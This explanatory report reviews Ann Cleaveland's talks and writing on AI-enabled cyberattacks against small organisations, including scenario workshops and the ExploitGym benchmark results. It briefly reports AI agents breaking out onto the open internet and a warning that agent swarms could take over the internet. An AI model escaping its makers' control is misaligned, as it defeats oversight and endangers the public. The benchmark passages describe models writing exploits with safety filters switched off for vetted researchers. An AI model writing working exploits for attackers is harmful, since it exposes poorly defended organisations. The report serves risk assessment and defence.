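# Ann Cleaveland's talks, interviews and articles on AI security and governance

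## Ann Cleaveland, her research centre and the record of her statements on AI

Ann Cleaveland is the executive director of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. She helped found the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics in 2021 and now chairs it. A cybersecurity clinic is a university course in which students give free security help to organisations that cannot pay for it. Before moving into security, she worked in climate philanthropy. According to Lawfare's profile *Ann Cleaveland*, she was senior director of strategic planning at the ClimateWorks Foundation, where she led efforts to make a large group of donors' response to climate change more strategic and science-based. She has also run the Berkeley Institute for Data Science on an interim basis. She has a BA from Rice University and an MBA in sustainable management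 from the Presidio Graduate School.

Most of her published biographies list cybersecurity futures and the communication of digital risk among her research interests. MIT Science Impact's *Ann Cleaveland* also lists "governance of cyber risk" and secure clean energy, while Tech Policy Press' *Ann Cleaveland* lists "governance of cyber and AI risk". The profiles are undated, so the different wording is weak evidence that her interests changed, but AI looks like a recent addition to a career spent mostly on strategy, management and public-interest security. None of the profiles mentions technical research on AI.

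Her writing on AI is mainly about who will be able to defend themselves against attackers who use it. In *Project Kaleidoscope*, Cleaveland (2026) argued that the most capable models will disproportionately harm community organisations, meaning the schools, small utilities, nonprofits, local governments and small businesses that serve a local area and have little money or staff for security. She wants to send people to help them because she thinks free software will not be enough.

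### The centre and its work on AI

The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) dates from November 2014, when the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation made the founding gift. The centre's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* gives the fullest account of its activities, as they stood that year. CLTC publishes research, runs Berkeley's Citizen Clinic, which opened in 2018, and organises scenario planning, in which participants describe several plausible futures and test today's decisions against them without predicting which will happen.

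Much of the centre's work on AI takes place in its AI Security Initiative, a programme on standards and risk management that CLTC launched about five years before the annual report. In early 2023 Jessica Newman, the programme's director, published *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, which offers guidelines to teams that develop AI systems. She designed it to complement the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the same year Anthony Barrett led colleagues in publishing a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as large language models that people can use for many different tasks. The profile sets out practices and controls for identifying, analysing and reducing risks.

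NIST chose the taxonomy as one of a small number of external resources for its online centre on trustworthy AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development included the profile in its catalogue of tools. These decisions by outside bodies are better evidence of influence than CLTC's own remark that it was "ahead of the curve" on AI, which comes from a report that also thanks donors and invites new ones. CLTC also says that several companies and government agencies have built the taxonomy into their governance of AI, but it does not name them.

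The centre also trains graduate students through the AI Policy Hub, which it runs with the CITRIS Policy Lab, another Berkeley group. The Hub's second cohort of six students worked on subjects such as preventing deception by language models and proving to the public that an AI system is fair. A separate CLTC fellowship paid for three student projects in 2023, on free speech and AI-generated content, a test for spotting synthetic media, and attacks against self-driving vehicles. Researchers from the AI Security Initiative were interviewing Washington State employees about their use of generative AI, to inform the state's guidelines on buying and assessing it.

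None of this is a statement by Cleaveland. Newman, Barrett and the students wrote the work, and its positions on AI standards are theirs. Lawfare describes Cleaveland's job as building partnerships, managing daily operations and looking after strategy, so she shares responsibility for what the centre takes up, but its researchers reach their own conclusions. The directors' letter at the front of the annual report, which discusses AI in the first person plural, is also a collective text.

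The centre's funding is relevant to how Cleaveland's statements on AI are read. In June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million to cybersecurity clinics, and the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity lists Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, among its other supporters. Google and Meta both build AI models. There is no sign that a donor has shaped anything Cleaveland wrote, but she proposes cooperation with leading AI companies, and at least one such company pays for the clinics she chairs.

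### The technical terms

The terms "vulnerability" and "exploit" recur in her articles. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, such as a mistake in a login page that lets in a stranger who types the right characters. To do harm with it, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break into or control a system. Writing an exploit has usually taken skill and time, and many known vulnerabilities never get one.

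A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. The software's maker writes it, but it protects a machine only once the owner installs it. A large company with a security team may do this in days, while a village water utility takes months or never does it. Until then the attacker has an advantage, because publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In June 2026, Cleaveland used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples. If models like these can find vulnerabilities and write exploits quickly and cheaply, everyone has less time to patch, especially those who were already late.

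### Where she has written and spoken

The record is small, and not every item is about AI. Besides the June 2026 article, it contains a few pieces listed on her World Economic Forum author page, a foreword she signed with two others in the Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023), and two sessions at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

| Date | Venue | Her role | What the public can consult |
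|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Joint report of CLTC, the research organisation CNA and the World Economic Forum | Co-signatory of the foreword | Full text |
| 17 January 2024 | Davos, session "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" | Presenter and moderator | Recording of about 31 minutes |
| 18 January 2024 | Davos, Open Forum "Cracking the Code" | Listed as a speaker, probably the moderator | Recording and a machine-made summary |
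| Undated | World Economic Forum website, three articles | Listed author | Articles |
| 5 June 2026 | Tech Policy Press | Sole author | Full text |

A signed article is the best evidence of what someone thinks, since the writer has chosen each claim and had time to reconsider it. The Tech Policy Press article is especially useful because Cleaveland alone signed it. The World Economic Forum's author page is harder to use because it lists three articles without dates or co-authors, so it is unclear how much of each is her own work. One is about a humanoid robot that engineers took apart in a laboratory, so it concerns physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The other two are about the reshaping of global value chains and hackers' search for undiscovered vulnerabilities.

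Lawfare, SC Media, Aspen Digital and the Institute for Security and Technology each have a page titled *Ann Cleaveland*, but none of these pages gives her views on AI. The Lawfare and SC Media biographies name no articles, and Aspen Digital's includes no events or remarks. The Institute for Security and Technology lists her only as a member of the judging panel for the Cyber Policy Awards. No podcast episode or press interview with her on AI has come to light.

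Several events in 2023 also have no record of remarks by Cleaveland. In April, during the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry gathering, the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) and the organisation Cyversity held an event on diversity in cybersecurity leadership. A photograph shows Cleaveland there with four other people. In June, more than 100 people attended CLTC's first Cyber Civil Defense Summit, a one-day conference on helping nonprofits, hospitals, local governments and small businesses defend themselves. The keynote speakers were Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Wendy Nather of Cisco and Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist. Cleaveland again appears in a photograph, but CLTC reports no remarks by her. The only record of the second summit, planned for 13 June 2024 in Washington, is the announcement.

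Cleaveland signed the foreword to the 2023 report with Dawn Thomas of CNA and Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum. They hoped that the findings would help decision-makers "seize opportunities and mitigate risks just over the horizon". Three people from three organisations will tend to sign what all of them can accept, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote which sentence. Her signature therefore shows that she endorsed the foreword, but not that it expresses a position particular to her. Her connection to discussions that others built on the project, such as the panel that CNA (2023) hosted on 10 October 2023, is weaker still.

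What Cleaveland says on stage may not be her own view. On 17 January 2024, the date given in the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2024), she presented the results of the scenario project and then put questions to Ken Xie, the head of Fortinet, a security company that had helped fund it. Someone presenting a joint project is reporting its findings. A moderator often asks a question because the audience would want the answer, and may even ask it because she disagrees with its premise.

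### The Open Forum panel of January 2024

The day after that session, Cleaveland took part in a public panel called "Cracking the Code". The World Economic Forum's *Open Forum* (2024) lists her with André Kudelski, who heads the security firm Kudelski Group; Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare; Kathy Liu, a member of the Forum's network of young people; and Lauren Woodman, who spoke about nonprofit and humanitarian organisations. The listing does not identify a moderator. Digital Watch's *Open Forum* (2024) summarises the discussion, but a computer system generated the summary from the recording, and Digital Watch warns that it cannot guarantee its accuracy. The summary, which misspells her name as "Anne Cleveland", is useful for identifying the topics discussed but not reliable enough for quoting her.

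By this account, Cleaveland asked who in the audience had been the target of a cyberattack, and about half raised their hands. When she asked who knew someone who had been a target, everyone did. She also encouraged people to join the field. She was probably the moderator, since moderators poll the room and invite recruits. The show of hands suggested that attacks are common, but people who attend a cybersecurity session are not representative of the public.

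Two of the points the summary attributes to her have more substance. One is that small organisations, including nonprofits and social enterprises, face cybercrime risks similar to those of large ones. The other is that young people and the elderly are susceptible to attack in connection with loneliness and "artificial intimacy". That phrase often refers to people's attachments to chatbots, and if she meant it that way, this would be her earliest known remark on a risk from AI. But the summary mentions criminals who may exploit people looking for companionship online, which fits a romance scam just as well, and she may have been asking the panel a question.

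Digital Watch credits the explicit discussion of AI to the other panellists:

- Zatlyn reported that organisations worry about attackers using AI to launch more attacks, and added that companies like hers use AI to study attackers and build better protection.
- Kudelski's concern was that AI lets hackers personalise their attacks and still carry them out in large numbers. He also saw a use for it in cheaper defence, if defenders combine it with an understanding of how hackers behave.
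- Liu expected more convincing phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, and suggested that people who know each other's habits of communication can notice when something is off. AI could relieve staff of routine tasks, she thought, but it might still favour the attacker.
- Woodman saw AI as a further complication for nonprofits, which already lag in technology and depend on commercial products.

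An audience member asked what organisations get wrong when they adopt AI and quantum computing. The summary has no answer from Cleaveland.

She may have discussed AI that morning in remarks that the Digital Watch summary leaves out. Digital Watch's speaking times show that she spoke for roughly 11 of about 57 minutes, or some 1,760 words, which the summary reduces to a handful of points. Only the recording would show how she handled the subject.

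The remark about small organisations connects most closely with her later writing, although the emphasis has changed. In the 2024 summary, small organisations face much the same risks as everyone else. By June 2026, Cleaveland was arguing that frontier models would leave them worse off than others, because they start with the weakest defences and are least able to recover.

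## The scenario workshops behind "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" and her Davos presentation

The report of December 2023 and the Davos session of January 2024 both came from the Cybersecurity Futures 2030 project. CLTC led it, with support from the World Economic Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity and CNA's Institute for Public Research. Fortinet (network security), Meta, Okta (login software) and Repsol (energy) helped pay for it.

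### How the scenarios and workshops worked

Scenario planners choose a date some years away and write several accounts of what the world might look like by then. Next, they ask decision-makers what they would need in each one. A measure that helps in all of these worlds is a safer choice today than one that helps in only one.

An earlier CLTC project provides an example of such an account. In 2018 the centre and CNA wrote four scenarios for 2025, which Merrill and Weber (2025) revisited in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*. In the scenario "Trust us", insecurity nearly destroys the internet economy, and companies hand their security to SafetyNet, an AI network that detects intrusions and patches vulnerabilities in real time. The internet then splits into a safe part under constant monitoring and a less secure part with more privacy. Readers can use the scenario to consider how much privacy they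 would give up for safety, even if they don't find SafetyNet believable.

CLTC wrote four new scenarios for 2030 between January and April 2023, independently of its partners. Andrew Reddie and Ruby Booth led this work, according to the report that the World Economic Forum published on 5 December. They built the scenarios around trade-offs between goals and values, and wanted people in different parts of the world to react differently. Lynch (2023), in *Berkeley CLTC Report "CyberSecurity Futures 2030"*, pointed out that the Forum's report contains the reactions but not the scenarios, which CLTC released in a companion document.

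Between May and September 2023, the team took the scenarios to Dubai, Washington, Kigali, New Delhi and Singapore, and met participants from Europe and the United Kingdom online. Each workshop brought together people from government, business, civil society and universities. Participants discussed the four scenarios and named the strengths and weaknesses that would matter most to countries, companies and individuals. The organisers used a similar procedure everywhere so they could compare the answers, and they considered these comparisons the workshops' most important immediate product.

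### What the participants expected

Participants mentioned AI about ten times as often as any other emerging technology. "Cybersecurity Futures 2030", the resulting report for the World Economic Forum, attributes this partly to recency bias, the tendency to imagine the future in terms of whatever is most urgent today. ChatGPT had come out only months earlier. Some participants feared that excitement about AI would distract from older problems, such as the poorly secured devices in electric-vehicle chargers and smart power grids.

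The most widespread worry, raised in every workshop, was that technology and crime were developing faster than anyone could make digital products and information trustworthy. "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" concluded that societies would have to "match the speed of trust with the speed of innovation". Security specialists traditionally protect the confidentiality of information (outsiders cannot read it), its availability (it is there when needed) and its integrity (nobody has tampered with it). The report predicted that by 2030 confidentiality and availability would matter less, while integrity and provenance (where information comes from) would matter more. Nearly all participants agreed that false and misleading material online had become a core security problem.

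Workshop participants disagreed about who should restore trust. Those in Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates thought a stable government could become a trusted "brand" by sticking to a long-term technology strategy. Those in Africa and the European Union put more weight on regulators who watch multinational companies closely. American participants disagreed about whether the government or the private sector was in charge. Participants everywhere called for public-private partnerships, but were about equally doubtful that these would work given the current incentives of companies and governments.

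The authors grouped the regional differences by level of economic development:

| Subject | Developed economies | Emerging economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Protection against large technology companies | Rules that keep up with innovation | Fear of being a testing ground, for lack of rules and capable regulators |
| Personal data | A balance between privacy and the benefits of sharing | Fear of losing control of data | Gaining control of data |
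| Adopting technology | Innovating to stay at the cutting edge | Controlling access and production | Getting access for the population |

The discussion of AI was similar. Participants in Kigali worried that companies were building AI models without African data, which could make the products unsafe to use in Africa. They wanted Africans to supply the data as equal partners. Europeans asked how they could know which products were safe if they depended on foreign companies to develop AI.

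Participants warned against too much regulation and against contradictory rules, but they thought that consistent authorities earn trust. "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" takes a firmer position, advising leaders to use regulation to counter the downsides of AI products. It does not specify which rules, or whether they should apply to the companies that build AI models or to those that use them.

### From one finding to a piece of advice

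"Cybersecurity Futures 2030" bases its finding on jobs on the workshop participants' expectation that AI and automation would do many entry-level technical jobs, while demand grew for people who can supervise AI systems, set policy for them and build them securely. If they are right, every country will want the same small group of experienced people, and poorer countries will lose theirs to richer ones. Young people in poorer countries may also lose the jobs in which they would have learned the trade.

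Participants thought that training could turn potential criminals towards productive work and so reduce cybercrime across borders. "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" therefore advises governments that want less of this crime to try to prevent mass unemployment caused by automation. It also recommends retraining workers displaced by technology and helping them settle into new jobs.

The link between unemployment and cybercrime is the weak point, because "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" gives no figures on how many displaced workers turn to crime or how many would stop if offered training. But the advice does not depend entirely on this link, since a country short of security staff would gain from training people anyway. Scenario planners look for measures like this, which are worth taking even if part of the scenario turns out to be wrong.

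### Cleaveland's share of the work

Cleaveland signed the foreword to "Cybersecurity Futures 2030", and the World Economic Forum lists her as one of the report's five lead authors, with Alan Cohn, Matthew Nagamine, Dawn Thomas and Alison Rimsky Vernon. Her name comes first because the list is alphabetical. Much of the report describes what participants thought, and the fears voiced in Kigali or the hopes in Singapore are not her opinions. The recommendations are closer to her own position because the lead authors chose them, but the report does not separate her contribution from the others'.

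She also helped explain the project to outsiders. At the online panel in October 2023, two months before publication, CNA had Thomas describe the project's aims and Cleaveland introduce the scenarios. She did much the same in Davos for a more prominent audience.

### The Davos presentation and the dialogue with Ken Xie

Digital Watch's summary of the Davos session is computer-generated, like its summary of the Open Forum panel, and calls for the same care. Cleaveland opened by arguing for the use of scenarios and describing the factors that go into them, including technology, climate change, politics and the economy. She also showed a news bulletin from an imagined future, a video of under two minutes made with off-the-shelf AI tools. Its stories included a break-in at a chip factory in Dresden, doubts about the software in voting machines, and record profits at AI companies.

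The software-generated summary presents this fiction as fact. Its account of the World Economic Forum session lists the Dresden investigation as evidence for Cleaveland's arguments. It also attributes to her a call to focus on AI safety and security, but the only support it gives is the bulletin's news about AI profits and car factories. She may well have made such a call, but the summary is poor evidence for it.

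Her main message is better documented. She organised the findings under "trust, tempo and talent", and the World Economic Forum's *Reflections on Davos 2024* (2024) uses the same three words to sum up the project. Tempo refers to the speed at which people and devices come online, which gives attackers more targets. Talent covers the competition for specialists and basic security education for the public. Cleaveland also raised the difficulties faced by small businesses, nonprofits and small cities, which became central to her writing on AI in 2026.

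Xie's argument was mostly about the structure of the industry. He said the internet's designers had built it to connect a few universities and government bodies that trusted each other equally, and that it now needed "an infrastructure that can handle different trust levels and applications". He thought the security industry was too fragmented, with no company holding more than a tenth of the market, and that mergers would make protection cheaper. He rejected the objection that fewer suppliers would leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Cleaveland probably raised it, since she was asking the questions. The summary's detailed list of arguments attributes the case for mergers to Xie. Its section on Cleaveland repeats that case, but there is no good reason to think she shared his view. She did agree with him on training, which Fortinet offers free through some 600 universities.

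Xie also made the session's clearest statements about AI. He expected it to speed up the response to attacks and cut the cost of supporting customers, so that small businesses could afford protection. He described a race between attackers and defenders to make use of it first. Two years later, Cleaveland was less hopeful than Xie about what cheap tools could do for small organisations, arguing that they would need people as well as software.

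Fortinet helped pay for the project and sells the kind of network security Xie was recommending. It is also a founding member of the Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity and has a seat on its board, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Fortinet to spotlight cybercrime incentives at Davos* (2026). Xie's support therefore adds little weight to the findings, though his point about cost may still be right.

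### What workshops can and cannot establish

A workshop of this kind shows what informed people find plausible and what worries them, but not how likely any of it is, and "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" does not claim otherwise. AI's tenfold lead over other technologies reflects the attention it was getting in mid-2023.

The regional comparisons are also less solid than they look. "Cybersecurity Futures 2030" acknowledges that one workshop in New Delhi could not represent India, and that one in Kigali could not represent all of Africa. It does not report how many people took part. The European group met online while the others met in person, which may have affected what people said.

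It is also unclear where one of the main findings came from. Before these workshops, Bouckaert predicted in *7 trends that could shape the future of cybersecurity in 2030* that security would become less about confidentiality and more about integrity and provenance. Cleaveland and Nagamine were co-authors, as Fraser (2023) noted on 3 March in *Seven trends that could shape the future of cybersecurity in 2030*. The December report makes the same prediction in almost the same words. Bouckaert's article drew on earlier workshops, so the two sets of participants may have agreed, or the organisers may have taken the idea from the first round and written it into the scenarios for the second.

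The 2018 scenarios offer a better test because the date they looked ahead to has passed. Assessing their own work, Merrill and Weber found that the scenarios had correctly anticipated sudden jumps in AI and governments' treatment of advanced technology as a national asset. But the scenarios had underestimated fake audio and video and missed the rise of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until they pay. Ransomware spread because criminals began offering it to other criminals as a service, a change in business rather than technology. Merrill and Weber called this an "unacceptable miss" because the knowledge needed to foresee it was available. The 2030 report does cover criminal business models, but a discussion so dominated by AI could easily lead to a similar mistake.

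### The expectations of 2023 compared with 2026

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026, allows an early comparison with the workshops' findings. The report relies largely on a survey, so on many points the comparison is between two groups' opinions.

The prediction about integrity has held up only in part. Fake video has become a practical problem. Scammers in Indonesia used fabricated videos of the president to defraud people across 20 provinces, and in Ireland a fake video showed a presidential candidate withdrawing from the race. But confidentiality has not become less important. When the Forum asked about generative AI, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern for 2026, up from 22% a year earlier, while 29% named attackers' growing abilities. Security chiefs still worried most about ransomware, which is mainly an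 attack on availability.

The abilities of specific AI models now matter far more than the workshops behind the 2023 report suggested. The report said that the pace and scale of digitalisation would matter at least as much as what particular technologies can do, and that the biggest threat was "still more human than technical". In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation in which the attackers had used AI at every stage, from scouting targets to stealing data. By June 2026, Cleaveland herself was basing her warning on the abilities of two named models. People remain an easy target, however, and 77% of the Forum's respondents reported a rise in online fraud and phishing.

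It is too early to tell whether the expectation about jobs is right. In the World Economic Forum survey, 77% of organisations used AI for security, and 54% named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using it. Both figures are consistent with a growing need for people who can supervise AI, but neither shows whether entry-level routes into the profession are disappearing.

Participants in 2023 also expected AI to widen the gap between those with resources and those without. The gap is large. Among organisations that rated themselves highly resilient, 71% regularly reviewed the security of their AI tools, compared with 20% of those that rated themselves insufficiently resilient. Only 22% of the highly resilient group lacked the staff they needed, compared with 85% of the other group. However, organisations that are short of staff and security reviews will tend to rate themselves as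 less resilient for that reason, and the gap may have been just as wide before they began to use AI.

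## The tests and incidents behind her warning about AI-enabled attacks

Nearly two and a half years after the Davos session, Cleaveland returned to the weakness of small organisations in her June 2026 article *Project Kaleidoscope*, this time starting with measurements. She argued that AI models can now exploit many known vulnerabilities, and that the largest banks, the federal government and big software companies are racing to patch theirs. Community organisations cannot keep pace, she wrote, so the harm will fall hardest on them.

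Her examples include the small dentist's office, the food bank, the volunteer fire department and the rural electricity cooperative. "Patch Tuesday", the day each month when Microsoft and other companies release updates, means little to these organizations, yet they must fend for themselves against criminal gangs and hostile states.

Cleaveland does not estimate how many more attacks there will be. She does mention "bugmaggedon", the idea that once the public can use models like Claude Mythos Preview, attackers will be able to compromise the digital infrastructure of modern life faster than defenders can protect it. She attributes this prediction to unnamed others, though by the end she writes that "we can't afford to wait for bugmaggedon to occur". Her argument relies only on the weaker claim that AI makes exploits cheaper and quicker to write.

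### The exploit benchmark

Cleaveland's figures come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg; 185 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript; and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cleaveland credits "researchers at UC Berkeley", but the authors also come from three other academic institutions and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the benchmark, and the companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

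In each task, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and write and test code by itself) receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The agent has two hours to run its own code on the target with privileges it should not have, which it proves by reading a secret it could not otherwise reach. A second AI then judges whether the agent used the assigned flaw or got in some other way.

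| Model | Got in through the assigned flaw | Got in through any flaw | Assigned flaw, with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Cleaveland correctly quotes the two highest results, 17.5% (157 of 898) and 13.4% (120), but leaves out that the researchers had switched off the standard defences. These include shuffling the locations of data in memory, so that an attacker cannot predict them, and confining a program so that a break-in does not spread. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 (5.0% of the full set) and GPT-5.5 in 21 (2.3%). Current operating systems and browsers include most of these defences,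 so a school with reasonably modern computers has them without employing anyone. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to the school's risk.

In one run, GPT-5.4 started with five lines of code that crashed only a test version of V8. It developed them into an exploit that took control of the normal version, but it failed when the defences were on.

The models' safety filters were also off, under programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for approved security researchers. When OpenAI's usual filters were on, they blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Wang and colleagues made their requests directly and did not test whether a criminal could get past the filters by disguising them.

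Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. Each model had one attempt per task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still finding new exploits at the end. With those longer runs included, the models together solved 239 tasks.

GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task, so all 898 tasks would have cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each working exploit. An attacker would also have to pay to obtain whatever the researchers supplied and to deal with whatever they switched off, but $260 is still little money for work that used to require a specialist.

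The gap between the top two models is less certain than it looks from the figures, because Mythos Preview received some extra instructions and only a Claude-based judge checked its successes. In a comparison with human experts, that judge was right in 56 of 58 cases. In both errors it accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high.

A second benchmark from the same month, *ExploitBench* (2026), supports the general result. Mythos Preview gained full control in 18 of 41 cases involving known V8 flaws. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. The models available to the public at the time often reached the faulty code and sometimes crashed the program, but almost never got further. So in May 2026, most attackers could not use the model with the strongest abilities.

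That advantage may not have lasted. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the May scores probably understate what the best available models can do. But newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often classified a flaw as unusable and stopped early.

### From a known flaw to a break-in

Exploiting a flaw is only one stage of an attack. An attacker must first find or learn of a flaw, then find a target that runs the faulty software. After getting in, they usually have to avoid notice and move to other machines before they can steal or lock anything valuable. In ExploitGym, the agents started with the flaw, could reset the target after a failed attempt, and did not have to hide from a security team. The benchmark also did not include Windows, iOS or Android, which many small organisations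 depend on.

The agents showed some ability to find flaws on their own. Mythos Preview got in through a flaw other than the assigned one 69 times, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the agent found a more useful weakness nearby while studying the assigned one. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw and searched the program for another. Some of these may have been old flaws covered in the models' training data, so it is unclear how many were new discoveries.

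Known flaws matter more than new ones to Cleaveland's argument, because a utility that updates late is exposed to flaws that are already public. In this respect, ExploitGym fits a small utility better than a bank. The utility's attackers can also study the patch, which the agents in ExploitGym could not.

It is less clear that a lack of exploits holds attackers back. Someone who can trick a clerk into giving up a password does not need to exploit a flaw in a browser engine. If small organisations mostly fall to fraud and stolen passwords, cheaper exploits will add less to their risk than the benchmark suggests. Cleaveland gives no figures on how attackers usually get in.

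### Project Glasswing and the race to patch

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's name for its restrictions on Mythos before public release. Restricting a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The project is named after the glasswing butterfly, which can hide in plain sight. Cleaveland's title also refers to butterflies, since a "kaleidoscope" is a swarm of them.

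Small organisations can benefit from this even if they never use the model. When a software company fixes its product, a village utility that installs the update gets the same protection as a bank. But Cleaveland doubts that millions of poorly resourced organisations will stop postponing their updates. Glasswing could make software safer overall, but because patches reveal the flaws they fix, a rush of them could put these organisations at greater risk for a time.

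The head start may also be short. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts by the US bodies that advise on science, engineering and medicine, concludes that controlled access can slow the spread of offensive abilities. This delay is unlikely to last, because the technology spreads quickly around the world and people can get capable models from open-source developers.

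### The Canvas attack

Cleaveland's example of a real attack is the one on Canvas, software that schools and universities use to run courses. In May 2026, attackers used a vulnerability in it to steal usernames, email addresses, enrolment information and private messages between students and teachers. By her account, the ransomware attack disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions worldwide.

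Cleaveland does not say that the attackers used AI, and the attack is not evidence of what models like Mythos would add. She uses it mainly to show that education was already vulnerable, noting that the educational technology sector lags behind large banks, software companies and the federal government.

Canvas is also an imperfect example of a small organisation falling behind on its updates. A single flaw in a shared product affected thousands of institutions, including universities much better equipped than a village school. If the supplier ran the software on its own servers, no school could have installed the patch itself. Stronger security at the supplier would then be the better remedy, although schools would still need help to recover.

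### The debate over attackers and defenders

The National Academies' consultation supports much of Cleaveland's reasoning. Its experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because attackers can speed up more of their work than defenders can. AI can help attackers find targets and vulnerabilities and write deceptive messages faster. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate with other people and install patches without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. They also have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one.

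This would make an organisation with few staff especially vulnerable, because people do much of the work that is still slow. The consultation also calls for a higher basic level of security across society. Cleaveland goes further by saying who will suffer most. The exploit benchmarks cannot show whether she is right, because they test models against software. To find out, researchers would need to compare losses at small and large organisations before and after attackers gained access to the new models.

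The National Academies' experts think AI could give defenders the advantage in the longer term, through continuous automated defence and better software testing and design, but only with sustained investment and coordination. They also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cybersecurity abilities, which is a reason not to treat 17.5% as a general measure of danger.

Leaders of the AI industry have since given a similar warning. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) covers an open letter of 27 August from more than 100 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences and that organisations ranging from hospitals to technology firms were at risk. The AI leaders know their models well, but their companies also sell AI to defenders, so the letter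 is not independent confirmation of Cleaveland's view.

Some security specialists think such warnings have gone too far. In September, Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, an article on the security news site CyberScoop, after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out onto the open internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne considered the incidents serious, but complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though doing so would sacrifice some speed and capability.

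Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, stay in place or escape the police.

These experts were mostly answering claims about AI that acts against its makers' wishes, while Cleaveland is worried about people who use AI to attack. Martin's objection applies to bugmaggedon, since a high benchmark score does not show how attackers would bring down the infrastructure of modern life. It has less force against her narrower claim, which is about organisations that cannot run established controls, though those controls may well be enough for organisations that can.

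### The humanoid robot in Cambridge

The humanoid robot article on Cleaveland's World Economic Forum author page describes a machine whose owners could not tell what it was doing. A team at the technology consultancy Capgemini's laboratory in Cambridge, England, had bought the robot from a leading maker and spent a week examining its insides. According to the World Economic Forum, they found an onboard computer that they could not inspect and several persistent connections to servers in the robot's country of origin. Its microphones sent sound to closed-source software, whose workings outsiders cannot read. Its Bluetooth software had a publicly known flaw that let an attacker send commands to the robot.

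The Forum does not name the robot's maker. The findings are the laboratory team's, and they are better evidence about the robot than about Cleaveland's views.

Published research has found similar problems in a robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied its G1 humanoid and also found a Bluetooth flaw that let an outsider give the robot commands. The G1 sent a report to remote servers every five minutes without telling its user, on such things as its battery, joints and running programs. The researchers saw that the robot could capture and stream sound and video, but their limited inspection did not confirm that any recordings had left it.

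The same caution applies to the Cambridge robot. A microphone that feeds closed-source software could be used for spying or for voice control. A connection to the maker's servers does not prove spying either. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from the Czech research institute CIIRC, cites a 2025 review that found status reports and remote updates had become standard for humanoids. The stronger complaint is that the owners cannot check what their robot sends.

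The two accounts may not be independent. If the Cambridge robot was also a Unitree, the team may have looked up a known flaw instead of discovering a second one. Mayoral-Vilches, the G1 study's lead author, works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and he and his colleagues recommend AI-based defences of the kind it develops. Even so, they called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that the others are even less secure.

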